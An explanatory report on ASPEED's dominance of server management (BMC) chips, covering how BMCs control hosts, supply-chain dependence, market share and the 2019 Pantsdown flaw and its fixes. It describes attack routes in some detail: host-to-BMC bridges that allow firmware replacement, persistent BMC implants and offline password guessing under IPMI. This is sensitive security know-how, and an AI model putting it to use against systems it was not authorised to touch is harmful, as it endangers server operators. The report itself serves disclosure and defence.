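# ASPEED's dominance of server management chips and what depends on it

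## What a server's management controller does, and what it means to depend on one supplier

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that manages the server independently of its main processor and operating system. An administrator can use it to switch the machine on or off, view its screen, reinstall its software or rewrite its firmware remotely. Virtually every server now has one, up from about 80% in 2009, according to ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems*, and BMCs are now also used in network switches, power shelves and the units that distribute coolant to racks. ASPEED Technology, a company in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the world's biggest supplier of BMC chips, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Dell and HPE are the large exceptions among its potential customers, since their main server lines use other chips.

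A BMC consists of a chip and firmware, the software stored in the BMC's own flash memory, and the two usually come from different companies. Servers with the same ASPEED chip can run unrelated firmware, and the same firmware can run on chips from rival companies. Dependence on the chip therefore only partly overlaps with dependence on the firmware. A flaw in the chip affects a different set of servers than a flaw in the firmware, and a different company has to deal with it.

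### A separate machine on standby power

The host is the main computer that the BMC manages: its processors, memory and operating system. The host and BMC share a circuit board and a mains cable but little else. HD Moore's 2026 talk on BMC security, *Lights Out*, lists the BMC's own components: a system-on-chip (SoC, a processor, memory controllers and input/output circuits on one piece of silicon), working memory, flash storage, a copy of Linux and a list of user accounts. ASPEED launched the AST2600 in 2019, and it was the most popular BMC chip in 2024. It has three Arm processor cores, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. Arm is the processor family used in most phones, so a typical Intel server contains a second computer with a different kind of processor.

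The BMC's power arrangement sets it apart from other chips on the board. An auxiliary circuit powers the BMC as soon as the server is plugged in, so it boots and begins to answer on the network while the host is still off. The host's processors run their first instruction only after someone presses the power button or sends the BMC a command to turn on the host. The BMC keeps running after the host shuts down and stops only when the mains power is cut.

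The BMC starts before any program on the host, so the host's security software can't watch it start. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't clean the BMC, because the reinstall writes to the host's disk, while the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate flash chip. Moore gives the example of iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's BMCs that came to light in 2021. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place. HPE's BMC is not an ASPEED chip, but BMCs in general have the separation that protected the implant.

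On many boards the BMC has its own network socket, which operators connect to a management network separate from the one that carries the server's ordinary traffic. On others it uses the host's network card through a side channel, so the BMC and host share one cable and one switch port. The same chip supports both arrangements, and the board designer chooses between them. An operator can easily be wrong about which one is in use. Whoever wrote the access rules for a shared port had the server in mind, and on the brands Moore checked, a single management command switches a board between the two modes.

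### What one administrator login reaches

If a server fails to start after a bad update, its administrator can repair it from home through the BMC. She logs in through a web page and opens the remote console, which shows the host's screen and passes on her keystrokes. She attaches a disk image from her laptop, and the BMC presents it to the host as a USB drive. She sets that drive as the next boot device, resets the power and reinstalls the operating system. She can also open the host's serial console to read its text output, or upload new firmware to the BMC if it needs repair. None of this depends on the host's operating system. GIGABYTE, a server maker, writes that data centres with thousands of machines could not do without this feature.

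An intruder with the same login can do the same things. In a notice on guidance it wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) said an attacker could disable protections such as Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on the host's start-up software; manipulate data on any attached storage; and spread implants or disruptive commands across a network. All three use the BMC's ordinary capabilities and require only a stolen password. CISA (2023) adds that operators often overlook BMC passwords, firmware updates and network separation.

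Less privileged accounts can also do a lot. In nearly all the products Moore tabulated, operator, the middle privilege level, is enough to change the host's power state or choose its boot device. This is the level the firmware registers for those commands; what a particular machine enforces has to be measured separately.

### The links between BMC and host

OpenBMC is an open-source firmware project that cloud companies and, increasingly, server makers use. Its interface overview shows nine kinds of connection between a BMC and its host, with a caution that real boards vary considerably. Some are single wires, such as one that triggers a reset, and others are buses. One carries the serial console, and another gives access to the processor's temperature and internal registers. Over PCIe, the bus for expansion cards, the BMC acts as the host's graphics card, which lets it relay the screen.

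Moore sorts the main links by the direction in which control can flow:

| Direction | Link | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Host to BMC | The standard system interface, a command channel on the board | Add BMC accounts, set passwords and write new firmware, with administrator rights and no login |
| Host to BMC | HPE's own mailbox between host and BMC | Full administration with no login |
| Host to BMC | Debug bridges inside ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 | Read and write all of the BMC's memory |
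| BMC to host | Virtual USB devices and start-up disks | Type at the console and supply the image that the host boots |
| BMC to host | Direct memory access over PCIe | Read and write host memory without any program on the host |

Neither end of these links authenticates the other. The three routes from host to BMC require root, meaning full control of the host's operating system. Root is hard for an attacker to get on a machine that one company owns and runs, but a customer who rents a machine gets root with it. Moore reports that companies renting out whole servers switch the standard channel off.

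Direct memory access is the most alarming entry in the table, but the evidence for it comes from a 2019 demonstration on HPE and Dell controllers. Moore calls it trickier on Supermicro boards with ASPEED chips. An attacker would first have to clear protection settings and reboot the host, and the host's own memory protection might still block the attempt. Someone who controls the BMC may not need direct memory access, because supplying the boot image is a documented feature. CISA's warning about BMCs mentions this "pre-boot execution potential". Secure Boot should reject an unsigned image, but the NSA expects an intruder in the BMC to turn it off, along with other protections.

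Attackers can also reach the BMC through the hardware around it. The BMC polls parts such as network cards, power supplies and GPUs over a management bus, and they reply with descriptions of themselves. Moore finds no authentication on this path, so the BMC accepts replies from any device on the bus. A counterfeit or second-hand component could therefore attack the BMC without using the network or the host's operating system.

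### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators rarely deal with these links directly. Their tools send commands in one of two standard protocols. The older one is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell released in September 1998. They released version 2.0 in February 2004, and the specification's revision history ends in April 2015 (Intel, 2015). An IPMI message contains little more than a code for the type of device, a command and some data. It can travel over a network or through the system interfaces on the board (Electronic Design, *Fundamentals Of The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*), which include the command channel in the first row of the table.

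The IPMI specification itself has a security flaw. During login, it requires the BMC to compute a reply from the account's password and send it before the other side has proved its identity. The BMC must therefore store every password in recoverable form, and anyone who knows a valid account name can obtain the reply and use it to guess the password offline. The flaw has been public since 2013. All firmware that follows the standard has it, whatever the chip, so a buyer who changed both chip and firmware would still have it unless the operator turned IPMI off.

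In June 2020, the companies behind IPMI said in a joint message, hosted by Intel, that they planned no further updates to the protocol. They recommended Redfish, which does the same work through web requests over an encrypted connection. DMTF, the industry body behind Redfish, still extends it, with releases in March and July 2025 (DMTF, 2025). OpenBMC still includes both protocols in its list of default network services.

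### From chip designer to operator

ASPEED, which describes itself as "fabless", designs BMC chips but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The *ASPEED AST2600* entry (2023) in VGA Museum, a hobbyist catalogue of graphics hardware, names TSMC as the manufacturer of the AST2600, on a 28-nanometre process. This is weak sourcing for an important part of the supply chain, but the entry fits with *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026), in which the market researcher TrendForce places BMC chips on mature (older) manufacturing processes.

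A chip maker gives its customers reference code to build on, consisting of the boot loader, drivers and sample settings. A firmware vendor turns this code into a product. The American company AMI sells one, MegaRAC, to many server makers, and OpenBMC is the main open-source alternative. The server maker then puts the chip on a board, adapts the firmware to that board's sensors and power circuits, and ships the result under its own brand or to a cloud company's order. For example, an older GIGABYTE product page pairs three generations of ASPEED chip with MegaRAC across all the company's servers and motherboards. The operator then has to set the passwords, configure the network and install updates, and may fail to do so.

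Fixes pass down the same supply chain. If the flaw is in MegaRAC, AMI corrects its code, each server maker merges the correction into the firmware for each affected model, and each operator installs the update. A delay at any step leaves servers vulnerable. If the flaw is in the silicon, firmware can at best disable the faulty part, and only a new chip removes the flaw.

The chain also shows that a server can depend on ASPEED's chips without depending on AMI's firmware, and vice versa. GIGABYTE's servers with the AST2500 share that chip with Supermicro's X11 generation, but Moore identifies the X11 firmware as coming from ATEN, so a bug in AMI's MegaRAC need not affect the X11 servers. At an NVIDIA conference in 2024, GIGABYTE showed a management module that has a chip from the start-up Axiado and plugs in where the ASPEED module would go. According to ServeTheHome, it runs OpenBMC and MegaRAC,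 so a buyer who chose it to avoid ASPEED could still end up with AMI's code. Dell, which does not need ASPEED for its main lines, is among the companies that Moore associates with OpenBMC and its offshoots. The two dependences overlap most in the chip maker's reference code, where a careless default can pass to several firmware vendors at once, but only to those that build on that company's chips.

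### Four ways of depending on one supplier

The most obvious dependence is on supply, because a server maker cannot finish its servers without BMC chips. In April 2026, TrendForce reported that the wait for these chips had grown from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks because foundry capacity was short and suppliers served AI orders first. In June, ASPEED's chairman, Chris Lin, said the company's main constraint was supply-chain capacity, not orders (Chen, 2026, *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity*). By September the bottlenecks were easing (Han, 2026, *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease*). TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from nearly 20% to about 13%, but BMC chips were only one cause, and the waits for processors and circuit boards were nearly a year. The shortage was not deliberate, and a fire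 or an earthquake could cause a larger one.

A common design flaw is a mistake in the chip that is present in every server using that chip, whatever the server's brand. The debug bridges in the table are the standard example. ASPEED shipped the AST2400 and AST2500 with them enabled, and a server was exposed unless its firmware switched them off. The public vulnerability list has included this flaw as CVE-2019-6260 since January 2019.

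Shared firmware also spreads mistakes, from the firmware vendor to its customers. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, let attackers bypass the Redfish login. On 25 June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A server's exposure depended on whether its maker had bought AMI's code, not on whether it had bought ASPEED's chips. As far as anyone has shown, the flaw was an accident, like the debug bridges, and customers depend on the vendor's code whether or not anyone exploits a flaw in it.

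With leverage, the supplier, or a government with power over it, deliberately alters or withholds the product. No case involving a BMC chip is publicly known, but a government might, for example, order the chip's designer to stop sales to a rival state. It might also order the designer to secretly change the chip so that it accepts firmware signed with a second, undisclosed key, which would give the holder of that key everything on the NSA's list. AMI, the foundry and the server maker could also alter what they handle, so buying from a different chip designer would remove only some of the leverage.

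It may be hard to tell deliberate use of leverage from an accident. A halt in deliveries could be an embargo or a shortage, though an embargo would probably not stay secret for long. A planted weakness could stay secret for years. Even if an inspector found it, it would look much like a debug feature that an engineer forgot to turn off, because inspecting the chip would show what an attacker could do with the weakness but not whether someone put it there on purpose.

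## 2004 to 2018: How ASPEED came to supply most servers, and which makers use other chips

Chris Lin founded ASPEED in November 2004. According to ASPEED's management page, he had built a multimedia design team at the Taiwanese chip company Silicon Integrated Systems from 1993, and in 2003 led the creation of its graphics spin-off, XGI Technology. That background suited server management, because a BMC that relays the host's screen has to produce the picture as well as capture, compress and send it.

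Lin said in the Taipei Times that the inspiration came from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that Lin credits with the world's first BMC in 2004. Quanta's can't have been the first, because the IPMI standard of 1998 already assumed a BMC on the board. Lin may have meant something narrower, such as the first BMC with a remote console. Quanta is now one of ASPEED's biggest customers.

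### One chip for the screen, the console and management

According to ASPEED's product list, its main chips, from the AST2500 to the AST2700, all combine display output, BMC functions and "KVM-over-IP" (keyboard, video and mouse over a network). Each of these jobs once needed its own hardware. A server had a simple graphics chip for the monitor socket and a small processor for management, and an owner who wanted a remote screen added a card that captured the video signal.

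Putting the three on one chip removes the capture step. The host writes its picture over PCIe into the BMC chip's memory. One circuit sends the picture to the monitor port, and another compresses the same data for the network. The server maker needs fewer parts and less board space, and gets a remote console on every machine. ASPEED also sells versions without display support, such as the AST2620, for boards that don't need it.

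ASPEED introduced its first chip, the AST2000, in 2005 and began mass shipments in 2006. The company's timeline then shows a new generation every year or two: the AST2100 in 2007, the AST2200 in 2008, the AST2300 in 2010, the AST2400 in 2012 and the AST2500 in 2014, though the product list gives July 2015 as the AST2500's launch date. Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, invested in ASPEED in 2011.

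A rival also combined several functions on one chip, so integration alone doesn't explain ASPEED's lead. GlobalSpec's *Broadcom Inc. Integrated Baseboard Management Controller, Pilot 3* describes a chip with a BMC, a graphics controller, a remote console and the circuits for a server's older, slower ports.

### The purchase of Pilot

The Pilot line came from ServerEngines, a company in Sunnyvale, California, also founded in 2004. The network-card maker Emulex bought ServerEngines in August 2010, according to Network Computing's *ServerEngines Acquired By Emulex* (2010). The chip company Avago later bought Emulex. StorageReview's *avago completes acquisition of broadcom* (2016) reports that Avago completed its purchase of Broadcom early in 2016 and took Broadcom's name. Within months, the renamed company agreed to sell Pilot to ASPEED.

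ASPEED paid US$30 million for the product line, according to *Server management SoC provider Aspeed to see revenues grow 25-30% in 2016* (Shen, 2016). It paid US$11.386 million in cash and about US$18.6 million in its own shares. Avago had paid US$17 billion in cash alone for Broadcom, so a US$30 million product line can hardly have mattered much to the combined company.

Lin expected ASPEED to ship 4.5 million server chips in 2016, up 28.6%, which implies about 3.5 million in 2015. Shen attributes part of the expected growth to the purchase. ASPEED says it has been the world's largest supplier of BMC chips since the purchase.

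ASPEED continued the rival Pilot design for a time and lists a Pilot 4 with a launch date of December 2016. From then on, a server maker depended on ASPEED for supply whether it chose the AST2500 or the Pilot 4. The choice still mattered for flaws in the silicon, because a different team had designed the Pilot and it might not have had the AST2500's mistakes.

### Why server makers chose ASPEED

In 2015 ServeTheHome asked server vendors why they used ASPEED's chip, and they consistently said it was easy to implement. This is the most direct evidence available, since it comes from the buyers and predates the Pilot deal. However, it rests on one journalist's recollection, published nine years later without naming any vendors. What made the chip easy to implement still needs explaining.

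One likely reason is that the firmware was ready early. ASPEED's timeline lists AMI and ATEN as software partners in 2005, the year of the first chip, and Avocent, another supplier of remote-management software, in 2006. A server maker could therefore buy the chip and finished firmware for it at the same time. ASPEED may have needed ready firmware to succeed, but it wasn't the only chipmaker that had it. Thomas-Krenn's *Nuvoton WPCM450R IPMI Chip with AMI-Software* records several Supermicro boards of the older X8 generation that combined AMI's MegaRAC with a chip from Winbond, later sold under the Nuvoton name.

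Location probably helped as well. *台灣小型IC設計公司創立新事業之個案研究* (Chen, 2007), a master's thesis on how small Taiwanese chip designers can start a business, uses ASPEED as its case. Chen advises such companies to pick a technically difficult product whose market is growing steadily but is too small to interest large chip companies. They should also use Taiwanese manufacturers' influence over which components go into a product, and save those manufacturers time by supporting them locally. To overcome other buyers' doubts about an unknown supplier, Chen recommends sharing profits with one large customer, who then has a reason to use and promote the chip.

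The thesis dates from the year after ASPEED's first volume shipments, when it was too early to judge whether the strategy it describes had succeeded. Later events fit the thesis fairly well. Broadcom was willing to part with Pilot, as one would expect if the market was too small for a big company. MarketScreener's *Aspeed Technology*, an investment note, says that Taiwanese suppliers design and make over 80% of the world's server motherboards, and that 57% of ASPEED's revenue in 2023 came from Taiwan. An engineer in Hsinchu could visit most of the people putting the chip on boards. This would have been an advantage over Pilot's Californian designers, but it can't explain the lead over Nuvoton, which is also Taiwanese.

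Lin stresses price, describing a small single chip that gradually replaced bulky and expensive predecessors. ASPEED's revenue for the first four months of 2016 was NT$392 million. A full year at that rate, divided by the 4.5 million chips forecast for 2016, comes to about US$8 a chip. The estimate is rough, since the revenue includes other products and the calculation assumes no growth after April, but it shows that the BMC chip was a small part of a server's cost.

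A low price is a good explanation of how ASPEED displaced separate graphics chips and console cards, but a weaker one of why rivals with their own single chips stayed behind. Companies that hold a market by undercutting others usually have thin margins, whereas ASPEED's gross margin was 64% in 2024 and 68% in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Margins that high would leave a competitor room to charge less. Buyers also don't seem to care much about small price differences. ServeTheHome heard in 2023 that Axiado's chip would cost a few dollars more than ASPEED's, and thought the difference insignificant for a modern server.

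The remaining explanations, mature drivers and the work of moving to another chip, describe the same thing. OpenBMC runs on Linux, which needs a "device tree" for every board, a text file that lists the board's sensors, buses and control pins and where they connect to the chip. Hsu (2025) submitted the sixth version of the file for Meta's Ventura board to the kernel's developers in *ARM: dts: aspeed: ventura: add Meta Ventura BMC*, and it was 1,399 lines long. If Meta moved that board to another company's chip, the list of sensors would still apply, but someone would have to rewrite and retest all the connections.

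Supporting one board also makes it a little easier to support the next one that uses the same chip. Peter Shen (2025) submitted the file for another Meta board in *ARM: dts: aspeed: Add Device Tree for Facebook Anacapa BMC*. According to the notes on the sixth version, one definition now belonged in the common file for the AST2600 so that other boards could use it. A chip from a new supplier starts without most of this shared material.

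Public drivers may help ASPEED keep customers, but they came too late to explain how it got its first ones. ASPEED's timeline dates its OpenBMC-compatible product to 2017, when the company was already the largest supplier. Before that, AMI, ATEN, Avocent and the server makers held the equivalent code privately, and outsiders cannot easily compare its quality.

Server makers rarely publish what moving their firmware to a different chip costs them, but Supermicro's history shows that changing chips is possible. Some of its X8 boards used the Winbond chip, while its specifications list the AST2400 for the X10 platform, the AST2500 for X11 and the AST2600 for X12. Staying with ASPEED also took work, because the chip's processor core changed each time, from ARM9 to ARM11 to Cortex-A7. Switching to another supplier therefore adds the least work when a maker is about to redesign its boards and adapt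 its firmware anyway. Such moments have become rarer. Supermicro has kept the AST2600 through X12, X13 and X14.

The best explanation for ASPEED's lead changes over time. In the first decade, firmware partners and nearby engineers made a cheap chip easy to adopt. The Pilot purchase then removed a comparable rival, and since then the code accumulated for ASPEED's chips has given makers a reason to stay. A determined buyer could still use another chip, as some companies do.

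### What the 70% counts

The usual figure for ASPEED's share of the BMC market, 70%, comes from the Taipei Times report of November 2024. The report doesn't say who calculated the figure or whether it refers to chips or revenue. The figure most likely came from ASPEED, since the report covers a briefing by Lin.

Newer figures are no more reliable. A post on the investor blog brodoginvestment, *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*, summarises an unnamed analyst's report that puts ASPEED's share at about 70% and forecasts 84% for 2026. In March 2026 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES wrote that ASPEED dominated the sector but gave no figure.

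Market share depends on what is counted, because HPE designs its own BMC chip. Counting only chips on sale to server makers leaves HPE out. MarketScreener seems to use this narrower market, since it calls Nuvoton ASPEED's only competitor. If 15 of every 100 servers used a chip their maker had designed, a supplier with 70% of the open market would be in about 60 of the 100. Counting chips instead of servers also changes the result, because an AI rack contains many BMCs, and a supplier strong in such racks would have a larger share of chips than of servers.

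The 84% forecast is hard to believe as a share of all servers. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market researcher IDC, found that Dell and HPE together took 13.1% of the world's server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of machines, but if the two companies also made 13.1% of servers and used other chips in all of them, an 84% share for ASPEED would leave less than 3% for its remaining competitors.

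These doubts matter little for the question of market power. The standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. ASPEED's 70% alone gives 4,900. The total would be 5,800 if one rival had the remaining 30%, and 4,990 if ten rivals had 3% each. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. One seller with 43% is enough to pass that level, so ASPEED's share alone would pass it unless the 70% figure were too high by more than 27 points. At 60%, the share of servers in the example above, the index would still be at least 3,600.

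The index measures concentration among sellers, so it is a reasonable guide to dependence on supply but a worse guide to shared flaws. In 2017 the AST2500 and the Pilot 4 would have counted as one seller's product, although they were separate designs. Today an old AST2400 and a new AST2600 also count together, even where a flaw affects only one of them.

ASPEED is a small company for its market position. It had 148 employees in September 2025, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026).

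### Which maker uses which chip

ServeTheHome's 2024 article on Axiado lists the controllers of HPE and Dell separately from ASPEED's, along with regional chips for the Chinese market. Broader claims about ASPEED are common. ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC*, a 2025 report from the Computex trade fair, says that the company's chips "go into almost every server out there". The table lists the known chips beside IDC's revenue shares for the fourth quarter of 2025.

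| Seller | Share of server revenue | BMC chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | 10.0% | Nuvoton's Arbel, in iDRAC10 |
| Supermicro | 9.3% | ASPEED AST2600 on current platforms |
| IEIT Systems, formerly Inspur | 4.1% | ASPEED AST2500 on at least three boards |
| Lenovo | 4.0% | ASPEED AST2500 on at least two boards |
| HPE | 3.1% | HPE's own chip, in iLO |
| Huawei | Not listed separately | HiSilicon |
| Contract manufacturers selling directly to large customers | 53.2% | The customer's choice; ASPEED on many Meta boards, Nuvoton on some others |

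Dell's management controller, iDRAC10, runs on Nuvoton's Arbel chip and, according to ITPro's *Dell iDRAC10 review*, comes with every server of the current PowerEdge generation. HPE's equivalent, iLO, runs on a chip that HPE designs itself. Some of HPE's Cray supercomputers don't use iLO, so a machine's brand isn't enough to identify its chip. Huawei gets its BMC chips from HiSilicon, its own chip-design company.

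A flaw in an ASPEED chip therefore does not affect the main Dell and HPE server lines, though the chips in those servers can have their own flaws. HPE is responsible for both its chip and the firmware.

Linux kernel developers keep a public list of boards with ASPEED chips, sorted by generation. It covers some companies that publish less than Supermicro. A copy hosted by TOMOYO, a Linux security project, includes two Lenovo boards, the HR630 and the HR855X G2, under the AST2500, along with boards from Intel, Tyan and the Russian maker Yadro. IBM and Inspur boards are also on the list. According to ASPEED's timeline, Lenovo gave the company an award for technology innovation in 2019. Lenovo is clearly a customer, but this evidence doesn't show which chips its other servers use.

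The list includes only boards for which someone contributed a Linux description, so a company with few boards on it, or none, may still use many ASPEED chips. For example, the X11SPI is the only Supermicro board listed under the AST2500, although Supermicro's specifications assign that chip to the whole X11 platform. The list also doesn't show which firmware customers receive. OpenBMC developers use the list, and the X11SPI is on it, but according to Moore, the X11 generation's own firmware comes from ATEN.

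Meta is the best documented of the large cloud companies, and it has kept using ASPEED chips across more than one generation. The older entries under its former name, Facebook, include network switches such as the Wedge 400 as well as servers. Ventura, from March 2025, and Anacapa, from November 2025, both have an AST2600. The kernel's *History log of /linux/scripts/dtc/include-prefixes/arm/aspeed/Makefile* also lists Clemente, Santabarbara and Yosemite5 among the ASPEED boards in release 6.19.

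Other cloud hardware uses Nuvoton chips. The documentation for QEMU, a program that imitates hardware so that developers can test software without it, lists two boards from Quanta and two from Fii, part of the Foxconn group, that use a Nuvoton chip intended for very large data centres. It names the builders but not the cloud companies that ordered the boards. The engineer who submitted Meta's Ventura file also wrote from a Quanta address, so Quanta, one of ASPEED's biggest customers, has worked on boards with ASPEED chips and boards with Nuvoton chips. For cloud hardware, the contract manufacturer's name is an even poorer guide to the BMC than a server's brand, because the choice of chip depends on the cloud company's specification.

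More than half of server revenue now comes from such direct sales. The kernel's list omits cloud companies that keep their board files private, so it can't show which chips Amazon, Google or Microsoft use across their fleets. Cloud companies may also change chips with their next order. Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that Nuvoton expects new cloud customers to begin mass production.

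## 2019: A flaw in the chip itself

In January 2019, engineers working on OpenBMC for IBM's servers disclosed that a server's host could take over its BMC without a password. In *CVE-2019-6260*, Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) traced the flaw to ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips. They nicknamed it Pantsdown because they felt they had caught parts of the industry with their pants down. They had not examined any other chips, so their work doesn't show whether ASPEED's older generations or its rivals' products have the same flaw.

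### Why the chip has bridges

Inside an ASPEED chip, the processor, memory and input/output circuits exchange data over the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB). Everything on this bus has an address, including the working memory, the flash that holds the firmware, and the registers that switch the chip's circuits on and off. An AHB bridge connects this bus to one outside the chip. When the host reads or writes an address through the bridge, the chip responds much as it would to its own processor. The BMC's firmware takes no part in the exchange, so the host doesn't need a password.

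ASPEED built the bridges on purpose and described them in its programming guide for the AST2500. Firmware developers need a way to recover a BMC that no longer starts. Some boards have no BMC firmware, so the host has to drive the chip's hardware itself.

Some server makers already knew that the chip powered up with bridges open. Jeffery and colleagues called one of the bridges a known vulnerability and wrote that some platform designs used it as a feature.

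### The routes into the AST2400 and AST2500

NIST's official record, *CVE-2019-6260 Detail* (2019), covers eight cases under one CVE number. Two concern the same bridge on the Low Pin Count (LPC) bus, a slow link between the host's processor and older kinds of peripheral. The risk ratings in the table come from the engineers who found the flaw.

| Route | At power-up | How to close it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
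| LPC bridge, writing | Open | Set a bit in the BMC's LPC controller | High |
| LPC bridge, reading | Open | Turn off the Super I/O device | High |
| Graphics-card window | Open | Set bits in the chip's system control unit | Medium |
| X-DMA copying engine | Open | Confine it to the memory reserved for graphics | High on the AST2400, low on the AST2500 |
| Serial debug port | Open, with a hardware password | Set a bit in the system control unit | Low |
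| LPC firmware bridge | Closed | Leave it closed | Low |
| Bridge in the chip's management device on PCIe | Closed | Leave it closed | Low |
| Watchdog reset | Always available | Use the reset mode that leaves the bridges closed | Low |

The host reaches the LPC bridge through Super I/O, a part of the BMC chip that gives the host serial ports and other older functions. The bit that appears to disable the bridge blocks only writes, so the host can still read everything in the BMC's address space. To block reads as well, the firmware has to turn off Super I/O altogether. The host then can't configure its serial ports, wake-up signals, general-purpose pins or the mailbox it shares with the BMC.

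The BMC chip acts as the host's graphics card, and in that role it gives the host a window, a range of addresses that the host can point at any part of the BMC's address space. Firmware can close the window or block writes to broad regions of the BMC while leaving others open.

X-DMA is an engine that copies data between the host and the BMC's memory. It should reach only the memory set aside for graphics, but unless the firmware confines it, the host can use it to reach all of the BMC's working memory. ASPEED's reference code confined the engine on the AST2500 but not on the AST2400, which explains the two risk ratings. The flaw was therefore partly in the chip and partly in the code ASPEED gave its customers.

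The serial debug port opens a debugging prompt to anyone who sends the right password over a particular serial line. The host can't use the port. Using it requires physical access to the line, unless the operator has connected the BMC's console to a device that relays serial lines over the network, which is unusual.

The two bridges that are closed by default are a risk only if firmware opens them. Some firmware does so for good reason. On OpenPOWER servers, which use IBM's POWER processors, the host reads its start-up code through the LPC firmware bridge.

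The watchdog is a timer that restarts the BMC when its firmware hangs. In one of its modes, the restart also returns the chip's settings to their power-up values, which reopens all the bridges that start open, and they stay open until the firmware closes them. Open bridges hardly matter at an ordinary power-up, because on most servers the host has no power until the BMC has booted. When another developer made that point, Jeffery (2020), in *MCTP over PCI on AST2500*, cited the watchdog as a case where the BMC might reset while the host kept running.

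### From root on the host to control of the BMC

A program with root on the host can use the LPC and PCIe bridges to copy or replace the BMC's firmware, change the running BMC's memory, or stop the BMC's processor until someone cuts the mains power. A strong BMC password doesn't help, because a program that can write to the BMC's memory can change the password too.

*Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, from Moore's company runZero, notes that altered firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the server's disks. Jeffery and colleagues expected such tampering to be hard to detect. The altered firmware could be the official version with small changes, and a BMC without secure boot would start it normally.

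The severity of the flaw depends on who has root. NetApp (2019), a maker of storage systems, scores it 9.8 out of 10, assuming an attacker who can reach the BMC over a network and has no account. The engineers who found the flaw scored it as an attack from an adjacent network, and acknowledged that people debate whether the link between a host and its BMC counts as a network. For a company that runs its own servers, 9.8 is probably too high, because an intruder with root already controls the host and gains mainly a hiding place and a route to the management network.

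A score of 9.8 seems about right for a company that rents out whole servers, which gives strangers root access. One customer's changes to the firmware would remain for the next customer unless the company checked or rewrote the flash in between. Switching off the standard command channel, the precaution Moore describes, wouldn't have closed the bridges, because they bypass the firmware that answers on that channel.

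### One flaw under unrelated firmware

Jeffery and colleagues found the flaw on servers running OpenBMC, AMI or Supermicro firmware, including machines with x86 (Intel and AMD) and POWER processors. The machines had the ASPEED chip in common. A buyer who split an order between AMI and OpenBMC servers in 2018 to avoid a shared weakness could have had the same open bridges in both halves of the order.

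Supermicro kept ATEN's firmware when it switched from Nuvoton chips on its X9 boards to ASPEED chips on its X10 boards. Thomas-Krenn's *IPMI Security Updates* lists the X9 boards as unaffected, but the X10 boards needed a fix. ATEN's code presumably also changed between the two generations, but no code change could have added ASPEED's bridges to a Nuvoton chip.

Since ASPEED couldn't alter chips that were already in servers, each maker had to close the bridges in its own firmware, often in several versions. For Supermicro, Thomas-Krenn lists five firmware versions with the fix: one for the X10 boards, two for the X11 boards (which came with either ASPEED chip) and two for its AMD boards. Some servers also needed changes to the host's firmware.

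Whether this was a flaw in the chip or in the firmware depends partly on definition. Each bridge worked as ASPEED had designed it, and firmware could close nearly all of them. But the unsafe starting state was built into the chip, and so was the LPC bit that blocks writes but not reads. Every firmware developer who used the chip had to know about both.

The distinction was easy to miss. NetApp told its customers that "ASPEED BMC firmware through 2.6" was vulnerable. That number comes from the original disclosure, where it refers to a version of OpenBMC, so an administrator whose server ran AMI's firmware could not have learned anything from it.

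### Why the bridges were hard to close

Other software relied on the open bridges. GIGABYTE's *ASPEED AST2400 & AST2500 Security Vunerabilities (CVE-2019-6260)* (2019), a notice first issued on 26 March, advised customers to start by updating the BIOS, the host's start-up firmware. On 4 September, GIGABYTE added that customers could no longer install Debian 8, Red Hat 7.3 or CentOS 6.9 after the BMC update. The graphics driver in these older versions of Linux used the graphics-card window to draw an ordinary screen, so installation failed once the update closed that window. Customers could avoid the problem with a start-up option that stops Linux from changing the graphics mode.

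Jeffery described the same problem in Linux kernels before about version 4.12. It was worse on POWER servers, whose error handling reacts to invalid accesses.

Turning off Super I/O, the device through which a host can read its BMC's memory, caused more lasting trouble. POWER servers could run without it, but others could not. In 2022 an engineer at Akamai, a content-delivery and cloud company, had at least one system whose BIOS needed Super I/O to set up its serial ports. In October 2023, almost five years after the disclosure, the OpenBMC developer Zev Weiss was preparing a new platform with an AST2500 and had a similar problem, according to the exchange in Jeffery (2023), *Aspeed SuperIO runtime management*. The host's firmware switched on its serial port early in start-up, so Super I/O had to be on by then.

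OpenBMC made its fix opt-in because of these side effects. The people who maintain each board's firmware know which features the board uses, and applying the fix to every board would have broken features that some boards use. But if a maintainer took no action, the bridges stayed open, as they are by default on the chip.

The fix was also missing from OpenBMC's newer boot loader. Weiss pointed this out in *aspeed: add CONFIG_ASPEED_ISOLATE_BMC* (April 2022) and proposed a version for the AST2500, again opt-in. He was tempted to close the bridges by default but worried about existing systems that depended on them. Joel Stanley, who maintained the boot loader, told him to reverse the default, since closing the bridges would be "doing the industry a favour".

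The developers then disagreed about whether to allow exceptions. Ryan Chen, an ASPEED engineer, wanted the bridges closed with no option to reopen them. Jeffery replied, in *aspeed: Disable backdoor interfaces* (2022), that anyone who needed one bridge would remove the whole patch, reopening all of them. Jeffery was surely right about how developers behave under a deadline, and his view prevailed. The final version has options for Super I/O and the debug port, available only when another option, whose name contains the words "dangerous backdoors", is enabled.

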